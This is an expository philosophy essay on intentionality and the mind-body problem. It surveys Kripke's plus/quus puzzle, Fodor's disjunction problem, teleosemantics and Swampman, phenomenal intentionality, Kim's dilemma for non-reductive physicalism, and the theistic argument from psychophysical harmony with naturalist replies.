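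Chisholm claims that we can describe everything non-psychological without intentional sentences, but cannot describe beliefs and wishes without them unless we invent special terms that we need for nothing else. For example, instead of saying that a cash register "knows that 7 and 5 are 12", we can say that it produces a slip marked "12" when someone presses the keys for 7 and 5.

He tested the thesis on expectation, which he thought the easiest case for his opponents. Suppose Jones expects to meet his aunt at the railway station within twenty-five minutes. We might say that he is in a bodily state that would be fulfilled if he met her there and disrupted if he did not. But Jones might meet his aunt and take her for someone else, or meet her at the station while believing it is the bus terminal. To exclude these cases, we have to add what Jones perceives and believes, and perceiving and believing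 are the kinds of state we were trying to define.

The failure of one definition doesn't show that every definition will fail. The third mark is also not peculiar to minds, because it can be a law of nature that all Ps are Q without being a law that all Ps are R, even if everything that is Q happens to be R. W. V. Quine nevertheless agreed with Chisholm that nobody can reduce talk of beliefs to other talk, and concluded in 1960 that we must choose between physicalism and a science of intentional states. Non-reductive physicalists reject this choice. If Fodor is right that economists can talk about money without defining it physically, psychologists can do the same with belief.

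### Plus, quus and a fox in the dark

Saul Kripke raised a different problem in 1982, in a book on Wittgenstein. Suppose that the cook has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Asked for 68 + 57, the cook answers 125. A sceptic says that the answer should be 5, because by "plus" the cook has always meant *quus*:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57; otherwise x quus y = 5.

Every sum the cook has ever done fits both functions. The sceptic allows the cook a perfect memory and access to every fact about the cook's past behaviour and mental life, so the question is what makes it true that the cook meant one function by "plus" and not the other, rather than how the cook could find out.

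The cook might cite a general rule for adding, but the sceptic can reinterpret the words of the rule in the same way. A more promising answer is that the cook was *disposed* to say 125 even before anyone asked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out the main objections. People are disposed to make some mistakes, and if dispositions fixed what people mean, those wrong answers would count as right. Some numbers are too big for any human to add, and the sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from plus only for those numbers. Finally, a disposition is a fact about what the cook would say, but what the cook means by "plus" seems to settle what the cook *should* say.

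Simon Blackburn replied that dispositions can extend to places where nothing will ever trigger them. A glass on Earth would break if someone struck it on Alpha Centauri. Perhaps the cook would likewise give the sum of two enormous numbers, given enough time and memory. Paul Boghossian answered that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri without changing its nature, whereas the cook would need a brain the size of the universe. With a brain like that, the cook would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but this doesn't show that the cook has the potential to be world champion.

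David Lewis thought that what we mean depends partly on which candidate meanings are objectively more natural. Adding is more natural than "quadding", just as being green is more natural than being green until some date and blue afterwards, so adding is a better candidate for what the cook means. This seems to me the best reductive reply. But Boghossian doubts that one notion of naturalness could cover both colours and mathematical functions, and we usually know what we mean without working out which candidate is most natural.

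Jerry Fodor's *disjunction problem* arises for theories that say a brain state gets its content from its causes. Suppose that a state X in the cook's brain means *dog* because dogs cause it. A fox in poor light sometimes causes X too. We want to say that the cook has mistaken a fox for a dog. But if X means whatever causes it, it means *dog or fox*, and the cook has made no mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* adds that X might also be caused by a blow to the head, a dose of LSD, or the pattern that a dog makes on the retina. A causal theory has to exclude all these other causes from X's content without assuming that X already means *dog*.

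### Because it follows

Suppose a cook reasons that any pan left on a flame for ten minutes is hot, that this pan has been on one for ten minutes, and that it is therefore hot. The cook accepts the conclusion because it follows from the premises. But if the physical world is causally closed, the brain event that realizes this conclusion has a sufficient physical cause, and the laws of physics include nothing about meaning or logic.

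Victor Reppert, developing an argument by the writer C. S. Lewis, holds that if causes that have nothing to do with reasons fully explain a belief, nobody holds it for good reasons. A naturalist could then not trust any reasoning, including the reasoning that led to naturalism. Reppert uses this *argument from reason* to support theism. Elizabeth Anscombe had objected to Lewis in 1948 that a cause of a belief and a ground for it answer different questions, so giving one does not exclude the other. This shows that the two can coexist, but not that the ground ever affects what the cook believes. Reppert's premise is close to the exclusion premise in Kim's argument, and the replies to Kim are relevant here too.

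The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)* describes Fodor's more direct answer, that thinking is a computational process over mental representations. A representation has a physical form as well as a meaning, as a written sentence does. Someone could build a machine that responds only to the forms of its symbols but adds "Q" to its list whenever the list contains "P" and "if P then Q". The machine never derives a falsehood from truths, so a physical process can conform to logic. But Chisholm's cash register produces correct sums without thinking about numbers, so Fodor also needs a theory of what makes a mental symbol mean something.

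James Ross argued in 1992 that no such theory could be physical:

1. Formal thinking, such as adding or drawing a valid inference, is determinate. Someone who adds is really adding, and not doing something that has merely resembled adding so far.
2. No physical process is determinate in this way, since whatever it has done also fits some function like quus.
3. So formal thinking is not a physical process.

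Ross in effect accepts the sceptic's argument that physical facts don't settle whether someone means plus, but he does not conclude that nobody means plus. A physicalist can reply, with Lewis, that some functions are more natural than others, or accept that our thoughts are less determinate than they seem. Ross objects that on the second view we would never really reason validly, so we could have no valid argument for accepting it.

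*The Other Explanatory Gap* draws a weaker conclusion from Davidson's point that we describe minds by standards of rationality that don't apply to neurons. On this view, it would be as surprising for processes that follow only physical laws to regularly produce beliefs that fit together rationally as it would be for someone accidentally following a chess rulebook to play a perfect game of draughts. The obvious reply is that evolution and learning favour brains whose beliefs mostly cohere, because their owners do better. This makes the match between physical processes and rational beliefs much less of a coincidence, but it assumes that brain states already have contents, which the other arguments question.

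### A coin in a vending machine

Many philosophers are *externalists* about content, meaning they think that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings and history. In the imaginary world where the lakes hold XYZ instead of water, someone with a brain like the cook's would have thoughts about XYZ.

Fred Dretske compared thoughts to coins. A vending machine accepts a quarter because of its size, weight and other intrinsic features. A real quarter must also come from the United States Mint, but the machine would accept a perfect counterfeit. Neurons also seem to respond only to what is physically present. If the cook's thought is about water because of past dealings with water, its being about water seems as irrelevant to the movement of the cook's hand as the coin's origin is to the machine.

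Content depends on things outside the head, and this raises a different problem from exclusion. Kim's exclusion argument starts from the premise that a mental property is distinct from its physical realizer. This problem doesn't need that premise, so an identity theorist about pain faces it too.

One reply is that thoughts also have *narrow content*, which depends only on what is inside the thinker, so the cook shares it with the person in the XYZ world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the suspicion that narrow content is like the "narrow value" of a counterfeit coin. We could define such a property, but it is hard to see why we should call it value.

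Dretske's own reply separates two causal questions. Suppose that Lilian raises her hand in class because she wants the teacher's attention. Her brain state triggers the movement through its intrinsic features alone. But we can also ask why that state came to cause that movement. Dretske answers that Lilian learned to raise her hand because the state indicated that this was a way to get the teacher's attention. He calls what the state indicates a *structuring cause*. An electrician's work plays a similar role when it explains why a switch turns on a particular light, even though the electrician isn't there when someone presses it. Critics object that neurons respond only to local conditions during learning as well. They also object that Dretske's account gives the content of Lilian's belief a role only in the past, while we normally think her belief makes a difference now.

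Other philosophers say that a belief's content and the brain's physical features explain different effects. Physical features of the cook's brain explain why the arm moved forward, and the fact that the cook's belief is about water explains why the movement was an attempt to get water. This is true, but a movement counts as an attempt to get water partly because a belief about water caused it. The connection between the content and the attempt may therefore come from how we describe the movement and not from what produces it.

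### Hearts, frogs and lightning

Non-reductive physicalists think that thoughts have physical realizers, so they need to explain how a physical state can have content. Many start from the state's *functional role*, as functionalists do with pain. On this account, a state means *plus* because of the part it plays in counting, checking totals and so on. This suits non-reductive physicalists, since different mechanisms could play the same part. But the cook's actual habits include mistakes, so the theorist has to say which transitions between states are correct, which was Kripke's question. A state's role inside the head also can't distinguish a thought about water from one about XYZ, so externalists add causal links to the surroundings.

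Dretske's theory begins with information. A fuel gauge carries information about the petrol in a tank because laws of nature make the two vary together. Even devices this simple have something like Chisholm's third mark. A compass carries information about the North Pole but not about where polar bears live, although they live there, because no law of nature puts them there. But a state can carry the information that there is a dog only if there is a dog, so information alone can't explain how a belief could be false.

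Dretske and Ruth Millikan both appeal to functions to explain error. The column of mercury in a thermometer responds to air pressure as well as temperature, but its function is to indicate temperature. In living things, functions can come from natural selection. A heart has the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts that pumped blood helped their owners survive, and it keeps that function even when it fails. On Millikan's theory, one mechanism produces a representation and another uses it. A false belief is then a kind of malfunction, and a state can have the function of matching something that isn't there. This is a good start on Brentano's problem of how thoughts can be about things that don't exist. But having a function isn't enough for aboutness, since hearts have functions and are not about anything, and Millikan claims only that a function is necessary.

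The standard test case is a frog that snaps at small dark moving things. It usually catches flies, but it will also snap at a lead pellet. The state that triggers its tongue could mean *fly*, *food* or *small dark moving thing*. Where frogs evolved, most small dark moving things were edible insects, so natural selection would have favoured the same frogs whichever of these the state meant. Fodor therefore thought that selection could not settle the content. Millikan answers that we should look at what the state is for. The frog's digestive system benefits only when there is food, so the state means something like *food*. Karen Neander also bases content on functions, but she looks at what the frog's visual system has the function of detecting, and concludes that the state means something closer to *small dark moving thing*. Both answers are reasonable, which suggests that functions narrow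 down the content of simple states without fixing it exactly.

Human thoughts are harder to explain by evolved functions, because our ancestors did not evolve to think about things like skyscrapers. Dretske therefore proposed that brain states can also acquire functions through learning. Fodor asked what happens when a student who has just learned to respond to dogs sees a fox. If the fox would also have triggered the brain state during training, the student may have learned to recognize *dogs or foxes*. We can exclude this by appealing to what the teacher intended, but then we must also explain how the teacher's intentions have content.

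Fodor's own solution is *asymmetric dependence*. The cook's state X means *dog* if foxes cause X only because dogs do, and dogs would still cause X even if foxes did not. This fits cases of mistaken identity well, but an electrode in the right place could presumably cause X whether or not dogs did. Critics also doubt that a purely physical state would show this pattern of dependence unless it already meant *dog*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that no approach to the disjunction problem is generally accepted. Tyler Burge objects more broadly to theories based on functions, because accuracy and usefulness are different kinds of success. An animal's alarm system might serve it well even if most of its alarms are false.

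The best-known objection to relying on history comes from a thought experiment by Davidson (1987). Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and, by chance, produces an exact duplicate of him. This duplicate, *Swampman*, greets Davidson's friends and seems to write philosophy. If functions come only from selection or learning, none of Swampman's states has a function, so on Millikan's theory he has no thoughts.

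Millikan accepts this, and a physicalist can consistently do so too, because the duplicate test compares whole worlds, and a physical duplicate of our world would share its history. But this view is hard to reconcile with the idea that the cook's thoughts move the cook's body. If Swampman burnt his hand, he would go to the tap just as Davidson would, so the history that gives Davidson's thoughts their content doesn't seem to explain his movement any better than history explains what the vending machine does.

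### What is left after giving up reduction

Davidson did not try to build content out of anything simpler. On his view, a person's beliefs and meanings are those that a well-informed interpreter would attribute when trying to make the person mostly rational and mostly right about the surroundings. Claudine Verheggen, who develops his ideas, argues that having thoughts at all requires interaction with another person and a shared world, because only this could give someone the idea of being mistaken. This is an explanation of sorts, but it uses notions such as belief and interpretation throughout. Several interpretations may also fit a person equally well. Davidson thought this harmless, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, but this answer does not help anyone who thinks the cook definitely meant plus.

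Some philosophers give Kripke a simpler response: meaning plus by "+" is a basic kind of state that needs no explanation in other terms. Colin McGinn complained that Kripke's sceptic assumes without argument that it does need one. Kripke had called this response desperate, because it leaves the nature of such a state "completely mysterious" and doesn't explain how a state of a finite mind could settle what to say about infinitely many sums.

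A non-reductive physicalist who accepts this response must still hold that meaning supervenes on the physical, so that the physical facts guarantee that the cook means plus, even if nobody can say how. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Boghossian and Anandi Hattiangadi deny that the physical facts guarantee this. Boghossian argues that if meanings are determinate, they can't supervene on non-semantic facts, because human dispositions are finite. If he is right, a physical duplicate of our world need not contain the same thoughts, and both reductive and non-reductive physicalism are false.

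| Argument | Does giving up reduction answer it? |
|---|---|
| Chisholm's intentional sentences | Largely. Failed definitions are what a non-reductive physicalist expects, though we still need to know how a physical state could be about something that doesn't exist |
| Indeterminacy | No. If the physical facts fit both plus and quus, they don't guarantee either |
| The argument from reason | No. The worry is that sufficient physical causes leave content nothing to do |
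| Externalism | No. Content depends on the surroundings whether or not we can reduce it |

### Is aboutness an emergent feature?

Emergentists can agree with Boghossian that the physical facts alone don't settle what the cook means. On their view, basic laws produce thoughts in sufficiently complex brains, much as other basic laws produce pain. If these thoughts have new causal powers, the fact that the conclusion follows from the premises can also be why the cook believes the pan is hot. The argument from reason would then no longer be convincing.

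This answer has the same problems that emergentists face over pain. Neurons in a reasoning brain would have to behave differently than the laws for other matter imply, and nobody has observed this. The laws of emergence would also have to assign contents to brain states, and a person could think an unlimited number of things. A short law covering all of them would need a general principle linking brain states to contents, which is what Dretske, Millikan and Fodor were looking for. Emergentists who are externalists must also explain how a new power in the cook's head could depend on what comes out of the tap.

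John Searle's *biological naturalism* sounds similar. Searle held that consciousness and intentionality are biological features of the brain, as digestion is a feature of the stomach. Neurons cause them, and they are higher-level features of the system of neurons, as liquidity is a higher-level feature of water. He thought that only minds have intentionality in their own right, and that words and pictures borrow theirs from the people who use them. (Daniel Dennett rejects this distinction, because he thinks that natural selection gave our minds their intentionality in the first place.)

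Unlike a strong emergentist, Searle denied that the mind has causal powers beyond those of the neurons. He therefore doesn't have to posit new forces in the brain, but he also can't appeal to new powers to answer the argument from reason. His comparison with liquidity also has limited use, because someone who knew what the molecules in a glass of water do could work out that the water is liquid, but nothing Searle says about neurons would let anyone work out that a thought is about a pan.

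### Does aboutness come from experience?

Many property dualists avoid these difficulties by being dualists only about experience. They accept whichever functional or causal theory of what the cook's belief is about turns out to be best, and add that how the burn feels is a further fact. But they still face the same problems as physicalists with the examples of foxes, quus and the coin in the vending machine.

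In the summer of 2002, philosophers met in Santa Cruz, California, for an NEH Summer Institute on consciousness and intentionality. The NEH is the National Endowment for the Humanities, a US government agency. The NEH Summer Institute's *Philosophy by Democracy* gives the results of a poll at the end, which drew 28 replies, one of them from Chalmers. The participants answered the same question about each topic:

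| Is materialism true? | About consciousness | About intentionality |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 7 | 8 |
| Agnostic, leaning yes | 1 | 3 |
| Agnostic | 5 | 4 |
| Agnostic, leaning no | 7 | 5 |
| No | 8 | 8 |

They were only slightly more favourable to materialism about intentionality. Of the 25 who answered a question about intentionality, 21 thought there was a deep explanatory gap between it and physical processes, though 10 of the 21 thought the gap was either closeable in principle or not a gap in nature. For consciousness, 26 of 27 thought there was a deep gap. The group was small and had chosen to spend a summer on the subject, so its answers are no guide to the views of philosophers in general. But some people who had studied both problems did not regard intentionality as the easy one.

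Half of them, 14, also thought consciousness is crucial in explaining intentionality, while 9 did not. Terence Horgan and John Tienson argued for a view of this kind in a 2002 paper. They rejected "separatism", the idea that what an experience is like and what a thought is about are independent. Seeing a red pan already seems to present something red, with a certain shape, out in the world, and a brain in a vat with the same experience would seem to face the same scene. They thought there is also something it is like to think. An ambiguous sentence can sound the same but strike us differently once we notice its other meaning. On their view, this *phenomenal intentionality* gives thoughts a content that depends only on experience.

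This helps with Swampman, because if he has experiences, he has thoughts from the moment he leaves the swamp. The cook's thoughts also have some content that doesn't depend on distant history, so the comparison with a coin no longer applies to that content. But it helps less with quus. Kripke considered the suggestion that meaning plus is a special experience with its own quale, and rejected it because a feeling like a headache could not settle the answer to 68 + 57. Horgan and Tienson can reply that the experience of meaning plus, unlike a headache, already has a content. In that case, the experience plays the same role as the basic state of meaning plus and is just as hard to explain.

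Unconscious belief is another difficulty. While asleep and not dreaming, the cook still believes that the cold tap is on the right, but there is nothing it is like to believe this. Searle held that an unconscious state is about something only because it could become conscious. We could therefore say that the sleeping cook's belief is about the tap because it would produce a conscious thought about it. This works quite well for ordinary memories but badly for the early stages of vision, which psychologists also describe as representing edges and distances, and which never become conscious in anyone. A defender has to say that these stages don't really represent anything, or that they represent in some other way. If they do represent in another way, we can ask why the cook's beliefs shouldn't get their content in that way too.

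Phenomenal intentionality is also an awkward view for an epiphenomenalist. Jackson could say that the hurtfulness of pain has no physical effects while a wish for cold water still causes the cook to go to the tap. But if what the wish is *for* depends on experience, and experience has no physical effects, then the fact that the cook wants water does not help cause the cook to go there.

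## Are these positions stable, and are they really naturalist?

Some philosophers think that non-reductive physicalism and property dualism turn into rival positions when spelled out in full, even if they can answer every objection. Others think that naturalists should not hold these positions even if they are stable.

### Kim's dilemma

Kim thought that non-reductive physicalism was not a distinct position, because its defenders have to give up either their non-reductionism or their physicalism. If they say that a brain state guarantees pain in every possible world, Kim regards their view as reductionist. If they say that it does so only under our laws of nature, he regards them as emergentists or property dualists.

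The charge of reductionism is less serious than it sounds. Money depends entirely on physical facts, yet Fodor argued that it corresponds to no physical kind, and a non-reductive physicalist can say the same about pain. Kim may call this view reductionism, but it still differs from the identity theory.

In *The significance of emergence*, Crane (2001) defines non-reductive physicalism by two claims, that mental properties are distinct from physical ones and that they are properties of physical objects. Emergentists accept both claims, so Crane looks for another emergentist belief that a non-reductive physicalist could deny.

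Crane concludes that emergent properties must be distinguished by causal powers of their own, including powers over smaller things, because reducible properties can also be novel and unpredictable. Wetness is novel in the sense that not all the parts of a liquid are wet, and even strict reductionists accept that. Temperature is reducible, yet nobody could predict the temperature of a gas from a theory that mentions only molecules without a bridge law. But non-reductive physicalists also believe in downward causation, since they think that a cook's decision moves the cook's hand, and the molecules in the hand move with it. If the decision is not a physical property, a non-physical property has moved some molecules. Non-reductive physicalists therefore face the same problem with causal closure as emergentists.

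Crane thinks the remaining difference is one of attitude. Non-reductive physicalists such as Horgan insist that the link between mind and brain must have an explanation, while emergentists accept that it may have none.

The weak point in Crane's argument is the step from having effects to having *new* powers. If the powers of pain are a subset of the powers of C-fibre firing, then pain is distinct from the firing and has effects, but a complete list of the firing's powers would already include all of pain's. The argument doesn't rule this out.

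The more common answer to both Kim and Crane is that physicalists take the link between brain and mind to be metaphysically necessary, while emergentists take it to be only nomologically necessary. Crane mentions this in a note and finds it unsatisfying that the two doctrines should differ over the modal status of a link rather than over what exists. But the difference determines whether a physical duplicate of our world must contain minds and, on Bennett's account, whether the pain and the firing overdetermine the cook's movement.

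Claiming that the connection is necessary is not enough, though, because White's dualist also says that the psychophysical laws hold in every possible world. A physicalist has to explain the necessity. Functional realization explains it for the cook's wish for cold water, but no account of realization does as well for the way the burn feels. Non-reductive physicalism is therefore fairly stable as a view of states that we can define by what they do. As a view of qualia, it depends on a necessary connection that nobody can explain, and only the claim of necessity separates it from emergentism.

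### From non-physical properties to a non-physical subject

Property dualists usually say that a cook who feels a burn is a physical organism. Schneider (2009), in *Why Property Dualists Must Reject Physicalism About Substance*, argues that they can't consistently say this. On the *bundle theory*, a thing is just its properties, tied together by a basic relation. If the properties that make up the cook's mind include irreducible experiences, it is hard to see why that mind should count as physical. On the *substratum theory*, a thing also has an underlying bearer that holds its properties together. But the bearer has no character of its own apart from those properties, so it can't make the thing physical.

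Schneider adds an argument that does not depend on either theory:

1. A brain could exist without experience, as a zombie's does.
2. A mind could not exist without experience.
3. So the mind is not the brain.

Property dualists who believe that zombies are possible have to accept the first premise. The second is ambiguous. Nobody can be a widow without having married, but every widow could have stayed single, because the word describes a woman by something that might not have happened to her. If "mind" works the same way, the second premise means only that nothing counts as a mind unless it has experience. The cook's brain could then be a mind even though it could have existed without being one.

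Schneider finds it odd that phenomenal properties should be as basic as mass and yet be optional features of the things that have them: "Phenomenal properties get lofty credentials, but no office." But basic properties can be optional. In classical physics, a particle's position is as basic as its mass, and the particle could have been somewhere else.

She also borrows an image from Leibniz, who imagined enlarging a thinking machine until we could walk around inside it as if it were a mill. We would see parts pushing one another and nothing that explained a perception. This may show that experience does not follow from the arrangement of the parts, but Schneider needs it to show that something with parts can't have experiences, and it doesn't. If experience does not follow from the arrangement, the cook is not purely physical, but a property dualist can accept that, since it is more or less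 what property dualism says.

Dean Zimmerman published a different argument in 2010, based on vagueness. A brain has no sharp boundary, so countless slightly different collections of atoms are equally good candidates for being the cook's brain. If a basic law produces pain, something must have that pain. If all the collections have it, many subjects are in pain instead of one. If only one has it, the selection looks arbitrary. Zimmerman thinks a non-physical subject, generated by the brain, is as serious a candidate for having the pain as any exact lump of matter.

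This argument is harder to answer because property dualists, who think pain is basic, can't easily treat it as a high-level property with blurred edges, as physicalists can. They could hold that the pain belongs to some precise physical thing that neuroscience has yet to identify. That is speculative, but so is positing a non-physical subject. Pawl (2023), in *Scholastic Hylomorphism and Dean Zimmerman*, argues that Zimmerman's main argument against materialism, if sound, would also refute every form of dualism that treats a person as a composite, so it may prove more than most dualists want.

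Even if property dualists had to accept a non-physical subject, it need not be supernatural. Schneider sketches a "Naturalistic Substance Dualism", on which psychophysical laws ensure that a brain in the right condition comes with a mental substance, located where the brain is. She argues that this adds no new problem about mental causation, because property dualists already have to explain how mental *properties* could have effects. Lycan (2012) goes further and argues that substance dualism is no less plausible than property dualism and has two advantages over it.

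Such a subject would still be awkward for a naturalist who rules out souls, because a subject that could survive death is a soul, even if it has a natural origin. Spackman (2013) notes that many versions of *emergent substance dualism*, on which mental substances appear when physical systems become complex enough, allow that a person could survive death.

### Do basic mental properties point to God?

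The philosopher J. P. Moreland argued in 2008 that basic mental properties fit theism better than naturalism. For a theist, the most basic thing is already a mind, so the existence of other minds is unsurprising. A naturalist's history of the world begins with particles, which combine into atoms, molecules and cells, and nothing in that history leads us to expect pain. Defenders of such arguments add that the laws linking brains to experiences must have an explanation, that physics can't supply it, and that the only other kind of explanation appeals to somebody's intentions.

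Chalmers replies that we can add basic laws, as physicists did for electric charge. Moreland would say that this leaves the laws unexplained. But theists also leave something unexplained, since they do not explain how God's willing a connection between C-fibres and pain produces that connection.

Some theists appeal to the apparent complexity of the psychophysical laws, but Cutter and Crummett, who argue for theism in *Psychophysical Harmony*, doubt that this helps. If physicists found a new particle whose laws amounted to an enormous list, that particular list would be very improbable without God, but just as improbable with God unless there was something especially valuable about it. They do think the mere existence of experience is some evidence for God, because a world without it would lack important kinds of value, and perhaps all value.

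Thomas Nagel, an atheist, agrees with Moreland that physics and chance can't explain why there are minds. In *Mind and Cosmos* (2012) he suggests that nature has a tendency towards life and consciousness that nobody intended. On this view, which he calls natural teleology, some laws favour certain outcomes because of what those outcomes lead to. Nobody has stated such a law. A law that steered molecules towards forming brains would conflict with the evidence that the same laws cover all matter. A law that determined only which experiences go with which brain states would be compatible with physics, but it wouldn't help to explain why there are brains.

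Theism and dualism also don't have to go together. Schouten's *Theism, Dualism, and the Scientific Image of Humanity* describes theologians who defend dualism because they fear reductionism threatens classical theism. He argues instead that consciousness depends on the brain and that non-reductive physicalism is a promising alternative to both dualism and reductionism.

### Why does pain go with avoidance?

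Cutter and Crummett's own argument starts from a more specific fact. When the cook's C-fibres fire, they make the cook pull away and treat hot pans with more care. The same firing comes with pain, which is bad and gives the cook a reason to do exactly those things. It could conceivably have come with pleasure instead. The cook would then have pulled away from a pleasant feeling, and anyone trying to be kind to the cook would have done the wrong thing.

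Evolution explains why we have some state that makes us avoid damage, but not why that state hurts, because natural selection operates under the psychophysical laws and can't alter them.

Cutter and Crummett call this kind of fit *psychophysical harmony*, and find it elsewhere too. When something round is in front of us, our brains prepare our hands to grasp a round thing, and we also have an experience that gives us reason to believe a round thing is there. We say that red looks more like orange than like green, and it does. A common cause in the brain would explain why the words and the experiences occur together, but not why they fit. Suppose one machine buzzes softly whenever it prints LOUD, and another makes a loud noise whenever it prints LOUD. A single internal mechanism could easily produce both the noise and the word in either machine, but in the second we would still want to know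 why they match.

They put the argument in terms of probabilities:

odds of theism after considering harmony = odds before × P(harmony | theism) ÷ P(harmony | atheism)

"Atheism" here means the view that the universe has no purposes of any kind. Suppose that harmony is 50 times as likely if there is a God, which proponents of this argument consider a very conservative estimate, and that theism starts out a tenth as probable as atheism. Theism then becomes five times as probable as atheism (1/10 × 50 = 5). If theism starts out only a thousandth as probable, the same calculation gives odds of 1 to 20. Harmony can be evidence for God even if it isn't likely on theism, just as stars that spelled out a religious message would be strong evidence for God even though nobody could have predicted that message.

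They first state the argument for dualists who accept causal closure, and then extend it to nearly everyone else:

| Position | What could conceivably have been different |
|---|---|
| Epiphenomenalism | Which experience each brain state produces |
| Interactionist property dualism, and emergentism with new powers | Which experience causes avoidance |
| Physicalism that accepts an explanatory gap | Which physical or functional state turns out to be pain, or to guarantee it |
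| Russellian monism | Which intrinsic nature underlies the structure that physics describes |
| Functionalism that denies the gap | Nothing |

Physicalists will object most strongly, because if pain *is* the state that makes us avoid damage, there is no pairing to explain. Cutter and Crummett reply that functionalism requires only that pain be some functional state or other. Before we look, it could be any of a great many, most of which would not make us avoid damage, so functionalism doesn't predict harmony any better than dualism does. They admit that functionalism weakens theism's prediction of harmony, because not even God could change what pain is identical with.

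They call this effect modest, but it can be large. Suppose we are 90% sure that functionalism is true even if there is a God. Harmony is then 50 times as likely on the remaining 10% of theism and no more likely on the rest, which gives a ratio of 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 1 = 5.9. With the same starting odds of 1/10, this leaves theism less probable than atheism, at 0.59 to 1. With an original ratio of 1,000 instead of 50, theism would be about ten times as probable as atheism. The result depends mostly on how unlikely harmony is without God, and there is no agreed way to divide up probability among infinitely many conceivable pairings. Cutter and Crummett can fairly reply that a message in the stars would impress us without exact numbers, but we know a good deal about how stars come to be where they are and nothing about how psychophysical laws come to be as they are.

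### What naturalists can say

Naturalism Next's *A Comprehensive Critique of the Argument from Psychophysical Harmony* (2023) sets out several replies, including the one in the last row of the table. Someone who denies that there is any gap between the functional facts and pain can't conceive of pain in the wrong role. That denial is hard to accept for pain, but most functionalists already accept it for the cook's wishes. A state that sent the cook away from cold water would not have been a wish for cold water. So harmony is a problem for non-reductive physicalists mainly over qualia, where they were already in difficulty.

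Another reply is that pain is bad only because of what it does, such as making us try to get rid of it. If so, anything that played the same role would have been bad. Cutter and Crummett ask us to imagine a mind with no body or behaviour whose experience is exactly like that of someone being tortured. That experience still seems bad. Even someone who thinks that nothing is good or bad has to explain why our reports about how colours resemble one another are true.

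The usual answer to arguments from design in physics doesn't work well here. That answer is that there may be many universes, and we could exist only in one that permits life. But creatures who avoided pleasure and pursued pain could also exist and wonder about their situation, so we should be surprised not to be among them.

The phenomenal powers view, on which pain makes us *try* to avoid it because of how it feels, may offer the best naturalist explanation of why pain is paired with avoidance. Mørch argues in *Phenomenal Powers* that if pain has any effects in virtue of how it feels, we can't conceive of it making anyone try to prolong it for its own sake. She argues that masochists aren't a counterexample, because they pursue particular pains for the pleasure or excitement that comes with them. On her view, then, the pairing isn't a matter of luck. Cutter and Crummett concede much of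 this for pain's effects on other mental states, but not for its effects on matter. We can coherently conceive of a pain putting out a candle on the other side of the world. Mørch accepts that she needs a further principle, that trying to do something tends to make it happen. That principle may be basic, but it alone would replace many separate coincidences. An epiphenomenalist can't use her explanation, since it requires pain to have effects.

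Saad's law, on which an experience causes whatever response it makes most reasonable, would also produce harmony. Cutter and Crummett have no serious objection to it, but they deny that it is naturalist, because it orders the world towards what is reasonable or good. Goff says much the same about a related puzzle, why our conscious thoughts tend to fit our perceptions and actions rationally. He finds three possible explanations, divine intervention, laws that involve value, and a basic capacity to respond to reasons, all "wildly at odds with naturalism". He is right if naturalists must think that nature is indifferent to value. But if naturalism requires only general laws and no gods or souls, Saad's law and Nagel's teleology both qualify. Cutter and Crummett don't claim that theism is better than views like Nagel's, so someone who accepts their whole argument could still be an atheist.

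Pautz accepts that harmony is surprising and calls the problem "a deeply troubling but largely overlooked element of the mind-body problem", but still finds God too improbable to explain it. He asks why, given how much suffering there is, we should not infer a God who loves it. Cutter and Crummett answer that a perfectly good God is a simpler hypothesis than one with an arbitrary taste for suffering. But the evidence also includes pain that serves no purpose. Chronic pain can last for years after an injury has healed, and a dying patient may be in agony with nothing to avoid. Naturalism Next's objection that the argument understates the evidence is along these lines. A God who chose the psychophysical laws for their value could presumably have made pain stop once it was no longer useful.

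Schmid has since raised a further puzzle for anyone who believes in psychophysical laws. In *The Problem of Psychonomic Harmony*, Schmid asks why the laws match the states of the universe so that there are any experiences at all. The laws might, for example, have attached experiences such as pain only to arrangements of matter that never occur. The laws would then hold, but nobody would ever feel anything. Schmid thinks that the possible solutions borrow from those to related puzzles, but that several of them run into new difficulties. The appeal to many universes looks more promising here than it did for pain and pleasure, because in a universe where the laws never applied there would be no one to find it surprising.
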